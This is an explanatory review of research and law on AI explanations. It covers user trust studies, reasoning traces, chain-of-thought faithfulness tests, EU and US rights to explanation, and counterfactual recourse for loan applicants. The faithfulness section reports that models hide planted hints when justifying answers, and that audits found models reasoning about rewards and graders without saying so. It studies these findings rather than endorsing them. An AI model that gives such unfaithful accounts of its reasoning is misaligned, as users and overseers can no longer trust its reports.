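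A second experiment varied the length of the explanations and the level of confidence stated in the replies. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest replies contained only a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Across all the models, the AUC for this was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement.

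People did respond to expressions of doubt. Steyvers and colleagues selected replies whose wording matched the probability the model assigned to its answer, so that "I am not sure" appeared only when that probability was low. With these replies, people estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the questions did not improve, because they lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted.

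### Doctors and a conversational assistant

Doctors who doubt a model's answer can often supply a better one. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 22 general practitioners used a conversational AI system to diagnose lung disease. Each doctor chose among three possible diagnoses in each of 40 cases. The study compared four ways of laying out the system's explanation and varied how often its suggestions were wrong.

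| Layout of the explanation | Diagnostic accuracy | Average time (seconds) | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 97.3% | 93 | 4.05 |
| Flowchart | 95.5% | 106 | 3.53 |
| Table | 96.8% | 88 | 3.02 |
| Highlighted text | 96.4% | 92 | 4.17 |

Layout had no significant effect on accuracy, though it changed how much doctors trusted the system and how long they took. The doctors made only about 30 mistakes in 880 diagnoses, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in accuracy. Because every doctor saw an explanation in every case, the results can't show whether explanations helped.

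The system's reliability mattered more. The doctors noticed when it made more mistakes. Their trust fell from 4.66 to 2.72, they took about 14 seconds longer per case, and their accuracy fell from 97.5% to 95.5%. These figures combine cases with right and wrong suggestions, so they don't show how often the doctors accepted a wrong one or whether any layout helped them reject it.

### Showing people the model's reasoning

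Many newer language models write out a long series of intermediate steps, often called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. Because the trace comes first, it might reveal uncertainty or a mistake, whereas an explanation written afterwards can simply justify the answer the model has already chosen. Users usually see only a summary of the trace, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't show it in full.

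Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether traces help people who can't solve the problem themselves. They gave 125 high-school graduates, in five groups of 25, difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for judging them correctly.

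| Shown with the question | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures fit that conclusion only for the one-sided arguments, which increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. The full traces increased acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and made no difference to wrong ones, a modest improvement in judgement. People shown arguments for and against judged wrong answers best, as in Si's experiment, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a gap of seven points could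 easily be chance.

The traces may have helped because a confusing trace was a sign that the model was struggling. When participants found a trace helpful for understanding the answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and 56% of their judgements were correct. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted the answer only 36% of the time, and 67% of their judgements were correct. If confusing traces were a useful sign, a summary could remove it by making the reasoning look clearer, though Palod's experiment is too small to test this.

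Reasoning traces are hard to read. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) lost track of the argument when a model corrected itself, explored several branches or jumped ahead. They checked steps they doubted by searching the web or comparing them with what they already knew.

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports that people who saw a model's reasoning trusted it more but made less use of knowledge that only they had. For example, a loan officer might know that an applicant's employer is about to close, but overlook this when reading the model's argument for approving the loan.

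### Testing whether written reasoning is faithful

A reader can't tell from a trace alone whether it reports what produced the answer. Researchers therefore plant a possible cause and see whether the model mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added to the prompt, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change. The researchers then read the reasoning to see whether it mentions the hint. The usual score is

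share of hints acknowledged = (answers that the hint changed and whose reasoning mentions it) / (answers that the hint changed).

If a hint changes the model's answer to 40 of 100 questions, and the reasoning mentions the hint in eight of those 40, the score is 20%. In the other 32 cases, the model justifies its new answer without mentioning the hint. Answers can also vary by chance, so researchers need to ask each question several times before they attribute a change to the hint.

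*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises the main results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that when a planted bias influenced models' answers, the models gave plausible reasons that didn't mention it. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models acknowledged hints less than 20% of the time. Reasoning models have generally been more faithful than other models, but they are still far from completely faithful.

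These figures describe older models, and the rate may have changed since. Evidence from 2026 shows that models still leave out things that influenced them. Anthropic's audits of its Claude models found signs that the models reasoned about rewards and graders without writing it down. Karvonen and colleagues also found unfaithful reasoning on prompts without planted hints. These results come from different tests, so they can't be compared directly with the 20% figure.

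A model that scores well on planted hints may still give unfaithful reasoning elsewhere. The test covers only one influence on the model's answer, which researchers already know about, and a model could learn to mention hints while leaving out all other influences. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hase and Potts of a training method meant to make models explain themselves more faithfully. The method improved results by 35 percentage points on hints but by only 2 on a more general set of questions.

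Other tests change the model's reasoning and check whether its answer changes. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues made models answer before finishing their reasoning, or removed some of the steps. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have needed the missing reasoning. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) shows that results from this kind of test are easy to misread. In its experiments, models received correct working for maths problems, but with the final line changed to a wrong answer. Mistral-7B, a small open model, gave the wrong answer 98% of the time, and the larger Qwen3-14B did so 48% of the time. With the original final line, both had answered every problem correctly. A researcher who altered the final line along with the steps might conclude that the model relied on the steps, when it had mostly copied the last line.

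### Checking the answer instead of the model

Whether an explanation is faithful is a separate question from whether the answer is true. Suppose a model chooses B because of the professor's hint and says so. Its explanation is faithful but gives the user no reason to believe B beyond the professor's opinion. It is still useful, because a user who knows that the professor is often wrong can discount the answer. Now suppose the model hides the hint and writes a mathematical proof that the answer is B. This explanation is unfaithful, but the user can still verify the answer by checking every step of the proof.

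A cited source can work the same way. A model may generate from its training the claim that Voyager 2 is the only spacecraft to have visited Neptune, then search for a page that supports it. If the page is reliable, a reader can open it and confirm the answer, even though the citation doesn't reveal where the answer came from. This fits Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when people can use them to verify an answer. It also explains why sources exposed Theta's mistakes better than explanations did, even though neither revealed how Theta had produced its answers.

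The benefit depends on someone checking the sources. Si's participants took two and a half times as long with the Wikipedia paragraphs as with ChatGPT's explanation, and most of Kim's participants never opened a link. Software could reduce the effort by showing the supporting sentence beside the answer instead of linking to a long page. Readers would still need to judge whether the source is reliable and whether the sentence supports the whole answer.

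A language model's answer can be correct even when its written working contains a faulty step. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) checked models' working on school maths problems and found that 31.6% of the correct answers to the hardest problems came with invalid working. A user who rejected every answer with a faulty step would lose almost a third of the correct answers to those problems. But a faulty step does leave the answer unproven, so the user has to solve the problem another way or find someone who can.

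## Can an explanation justify a decision to the person it affects?

A loan applicant who asks why the bank refused her may want to know the cause, meaning what in her application led the model to score it at 65. She may want a justification, a reason that makes the refusal legitimate. Or she may want recourse, a way to change or contest the decision.

Suppose the model takes ten points off a loan applicant's score because she applied on the bank's ordinary form, and the bank tells her so. On the bank's other form, she would have scored 75 and got the loan. The explanation correctly identifies the cause of the refusal but doesn't justify it, because the form has nothing to do with whether she will repay. She could use the explanation to argue that the refusal was wrong.

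The bank might instead tell her that her debts are too high. High debts can be a good reason to refuse a loan, but they didn't cause this refusal if the model hardly used them. She could spend a year paying them off, apply again and be refused again.

An explanation can be faithful and give a sensible cause without fully justifying the decision. If the model marked the applicant down for a short employment history, she can check that her dates are right. But the bank would need to show her evidence from past loans before she could judge whether people with short histories really default more often, or whether 70 is a reasonable threshold.

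### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

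Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to tell a person about such decisions when they collect her personal data, whether from her or from elsewhere. Article 15 lets her ask for the information later. All three articles entitle her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and to information about the decision's significance and likely consequences for her.

The word "solely" matters for the bank because a loan officer may overrule its model. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes a 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. The EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. A lender therefore can't avoid the rules just by having an employee approve whatever an outside score indicates. The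 applicant's claim under these articles is weaker if the officer really weighs each case himself.

Lawyers long disagreed about whether "meaningful information" included an explanation of an individual decision, because only the regulation's preamble mentions a right to one. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled this in the applicant's favour in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit, contradicting the assessment that led to the refusal.

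An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the woman should receive the data used about her, the mathematical formula, her value on each factor, and the ranges of data that are assigned the same value. He also wanted the firm to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice instead held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand either. But a firm still has to explain its system, even if the system is complex.

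The words "actually applied" amount to a legal requirement that the explanation be faithful, but the applicant has little way to check this from a short explanation in plain language. The court addressed part of this problem by ruling that a firm that wants to protect its formula as a trade secret must disclose it to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the applicant may see. Austria had a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, and the court found it incompatible with the GDPR.

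According to the judgment, the main purpose of the explanation is to let people express their view and contest the decision. The judgment therefore requires the firm to explain what caused the decision, but it doesn't require the explanation to show that the firm's score predicts who will pay.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers more of the bank's decisions, because it doesn't require them to be solely automated. Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* reproduces the article, which applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Systems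 for judging people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to *New application dates high risk AI system rules* by Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies.

It is hard to tell when this right starts. The European Union's July 2026 amendments left the date for Article 86 at 2 August 2026, when most of the Act began to apply. But they postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify systems such as credit models as high-risk. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the same date for those rules.

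The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation to national officials about the proposed amendments, explains that no system legally counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so Article 86 can be in force without any practical effect. The final amendments kept that structure, so a refused applicant can't expect to use the article before December 2027.

She may have to wait longer if the bank's model is old. For high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before the new date, the Act applies only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Read literally, this rule could let a private bank keep using an old model without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86. The bank might also argue that retraining the model on new data does not change its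 design. The GDPR would still apply to the bank's automated decisions.

### The reasons an American lender must give

American law required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit long before machine learning became common. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must give a rejected applicant its specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It can't just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards.

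The official commentary on Regulation B separates cause from justification. A lender must disclose the factors that actually led to the refusal, even if the applicant can't see what they have to do with creditworthiness, but it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. The bank would therefore have to name the form if it was a principal reason for her low score, but it wouldn't have to explain why the form mattered.

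This is a problem for banks with complex models, because attribution methods can rank the same model's features differently, and the bank has to decide which ones were the principal reasons. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, said that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender can't give specific and accurate reasons. In a second circular, in 2023, the Bureau added that checking the closest item on its sample form isn't enough if that item doesn't reflect the real reason.

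Circulars have less authority than the regulation because they only interpret the duty. The Bureau can withdraw such guidance quickly, as it did with 67 guidance documents in May 2025, but the Act and Regulation B would still require lenders to give applicants specific reasons.

### Counterfactuals as a route to recourse

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argued in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) that a loan applicant can get much of what she needs from a statement of what change would have got her the loan, without learning how the model works. The statement can help her understand the decision, contest it or do better next time. It also reveals little of the formula, which reduces the conflict with trade secrets. The Court of Justice came close to this idea in 2025, when it said the Austrian court could find it enough to tell the woman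 how far different personal data would have changed her result.

To find a counterfactual c for an application x, Wachter and her co-authors minimise

λ (f(c) − y)² + Σ |cⱼ − xⱼ| / MADⱼ.

Here f is the model's score and y is the score she needs. The first term keeps the new score close to y, and λ sets how strictly. The second term adds up the changes to her features. MADⱼ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature j typically varies between people, so a change counts as small if people commonly differ by that much.

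Suppose a simple version of the bank's model is

score = 30 + income − 2 × debt + 2 × years in current job,

with income and debt in thousands of dollars. The applicant earns $45,000, owes $8,000 and has been in her job for three years, so she scores 30 + 45 − 16 + 6 = 65. She needs 70. If the typical variation is $20,000 for income, $5,000 for debt and two years for time in the job, these are the smallest changes to each feature that would get her the loan:

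| Change | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Earn $50,000 instead of $45,000 | 70 | 5 / 20 = 0.25 |
| Owe $5,500 instead of $8,000 | 70 | 2.5 / 5 = 0.5 |
| Have 5.5 years in the job instead of 3 | 70 | 2.5 / 2 = 1.25 |

The method recommends the higher income because it has the smallest distance. The distance formula measures how much people differ and doesn't account for how hard it is for one person to change. For example, she can't simply decide to earn $5,000 more, but she may have $2,500 in savings that she could use to pay off debt.

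Following the advice can even lower her score. If she gets the extra $5,000 by moving to a new employer, her years in the job fall to zero and she scores 30 + 50 − 16 + 0 = 64. The counterfactual assumed that her income could rise while everything else stayed the same. To give better advice, the bank would need to know how one change affects the others, and the model doesn't include that information.

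Suppose she pays off $2,500 instead, over nine months. In the meantime, the bank retrains its model on newer loans and gets

score = 22 + income − debt + 2 × years in current job.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| At the first refusal | 65 | 65 |
| Nine months later, with $2,500 less debt | 71.5 | 69 |

She did more than the bank said she needed to, and it refuses her again. The explanation was accurate when she received it. The bank could avoid this by promising to honour its advice for a year, but it would then have to make some loans that its new model rejects. Or it could recommend a larger change as a safety margin, but some applicants would then do more than they need to.

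A change can also raise the score without making repayment more likely. If the bank tells her to use the other form, she gets the loan but is no better able to repay it. She may default, which would hurt both her and the bank. Recourse therefore depends on the model having learned what makes repayment more likely, and a counterfactual can't show whether it has.

Counterfactuals are less useful for contesting a decision. The 30 in the first formula might be 40 minus the ten points deducted for using the ordinary form, but all three suggestions in the table would be the same, and none would mention the form. Limiting the advice to things an applicant can change makes it more practical, but it also leaves out features such as age or place of birth, which may be her best grounds for a complaint. To contest the refusal, she would need to know how her score would change if those features were different.

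### What developers write for patients

Developers often have to turn a model's output into words that an affected person can use. *Beyond SHAP and Anchors* (Abba Omar, Gilles and colleagues, 2025) tested how well they do this, using 124 students in a graduate course on software engineering and machine learning. Most had some professional or research experience, with 63% having worked as data scientists and 51% as software engineers, including internships.

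The students had to explain a smartphone system that photographs the eye through a special lens and rates diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, from 0 to 4. Nurses or volunteers would use it in mobile clinics and patients' homes. The students received a trained model and spent about eight hours each designing web pages to explain the system in general and a single patient's result. They chose their own audiences, and for the pages on individual results, 80% chose medical staff and 45% chose patients, with many choosing both.

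The researchers judged each solution against nine requirements. These are the results for four of them:

| Requirement | Solutions that met it |
|---|---|
| Evidence that the model is accurate | 82% |
| Some explanation of the individual result, readable at least by machine-learning experts | 68% |
| General description of the system and the model's role | 64.5% |
| Explanations that are clear and accessible to non-technical users | 2% |

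Almost every solution (98%) showed the photograph with influential regions marked, often without saying how to read the markings. Most used Anchors, which finds parts of the input that are enough to keep the prediction the same. In their general explanations, 79% gave Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two sets of ratings. Few patients would recognise it. One student printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers.

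Misunderstandings of the tools were fairly rare, however. More often, students wrote for people like themselves, gave nurses and patients the same explanation, or ignored how people would use the device. Some reported in a table that the model was less reliable for certain groups of patients, but didn't warn medical staff to take extra care with those patients. Few told patients what the result meant for them or what to do next.

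Abba Omar and colleagues had expected a good explanation to include the meaning of the rating in plain language, a warning that the rating could be wrong, and help with deciding on the next step. Attribution methods produce none of these, so a developer who starts from the output of SHAP or Anchors may not be answering the patient's question.

The experiment also tested whether better guidance would help. Each student received one of six policies at random. Half of the policies were a single sentence from an American government document, and the other half added a detailed list of requirements, including language at an eighth-grade reading level. Some policies had the stated purpose of preserving people's dignity, others had the stated purpose of helping people work with AI, and the rest had no stated purpose.

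The detailed list made students more likely to describe safeguards against misuse and ways to report problems, neither of which the short version mentioned, but few did so even with the list. It had no detectable effect on whether explanations were accessible. The stated purpose made no significant difference to compliance. The first sentence of every policy required naming whoever was responsible for the system, but this requirement had almost no effect.

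Students were also poor judges of their own work. Thirty-one claimed to have evidence that their language was accessible, but the researchers agreed with only two. None had credible evidence of the required reading level, such as a readability score, and hardly any recognised that they would need to test the explanation on users.

The researchers didn't test the explanations on patients either. The 2% figure is their own judgement, and they admit they may be stricter than ordinary users. Some students also compared policies with each other, which could have hidden a real effect of the guidance. And a company would normally have medical experts to consult. Still, the students had just been taught about explainability, unlike many working developers, and the failure was nearly universal. Abba Omar and colleagues recommend teaching developers to write for a particular reader and to try their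 explanations on real users, but the experiment didn't test either remedy.

### Feeling fairly treated and finding a mistake

Researchers who run experiments on affected people often ask them how fair a decision seems. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Mireia Yurrita and colleagues asked 267 people to judge a loan decision, varying whether it came with an explanation, human oversight or a way to contest it. Explanations made people feel better informed, and a way to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight affected either rating.

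A bank that wants applicants to feel fairly treated should therefore probably offer an appeal as well as an explanation. But the ratings don't measure whether the explanation would help applicants win an appeal.

Ratings of fairness also depend on who benefits. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Ruotong Wang, Maxwell Harper and Haiyi Zhu (2020) found that people rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour. The outcome affected their ratings more than learning that the algorithm was heavily biased against certain groups did. If satisfied customers rate a model as fair for this reason, the bank learns little from them about its refusals.

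People sometimes accept a reason that contains no information, as Ellen Langer and colleagues showed in a 1978 experiment. A researcher asked people at a photocopier to let her go first, giving no reason, a real reason (she was in a rush) or an empty one (she had to make copies).

| Request | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| To copy 5 pages | 60% agreed | 93% agreed | 94% agreed |
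| To copy 20 pages | 24% agreed | 24% agreed | 42% agreed |

For a small favour, the empty reason worked as well as the real one, but for a larger favour it had no effect. Malin Eiband's recommender-system experiment, in which uninformative explanations raised trust, also involved low stakes. A refused mortgage is more like the larger favour, so applicants may read the reasons more critically, though neither experiment tested this.

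The content of an explanation can affect how fair people think a decision is when it directly addresses a possible injustice. In *Explaining Models*, Jonathan Dodge and colleagues (2019) asked online workers to judge the fairness of a model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. For some defendants, the prediction would have been different if only their race had been different. Explanations that stated this directly lowered fairness ratings of those cases the most. Explanations designed to give practical advice would leave this information out, because defendants can't change their race. The participants were observers rather than defendants, and the explanation pointed out the problem for them.

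Applicants can't count on a helpful explanation from an organisation that wants to defend its decision, because the organisation can make the explanation look acceptable while the model relies on something else.

A reassuring explanation could also make it less likely that mistakes are found. Suppose a bank refuses 100 applicants, ten of whom have a mistake in their file, such as a debt entered twice. If the bank gives no explanation, 30 applicants appeal, including six of those ten. If it gives a vague but polite one, ten appeal, including two of those with a mistake. Applicants are happier and the bank has fewer appeals to process, but eight mistakes go uncorrected instead of four. A survey of perceived fairness would favour the vague explanation. To detect the harm, the bank would have to plant known errors in test files and count how many people find them with a real explanation, an empty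 one and none.
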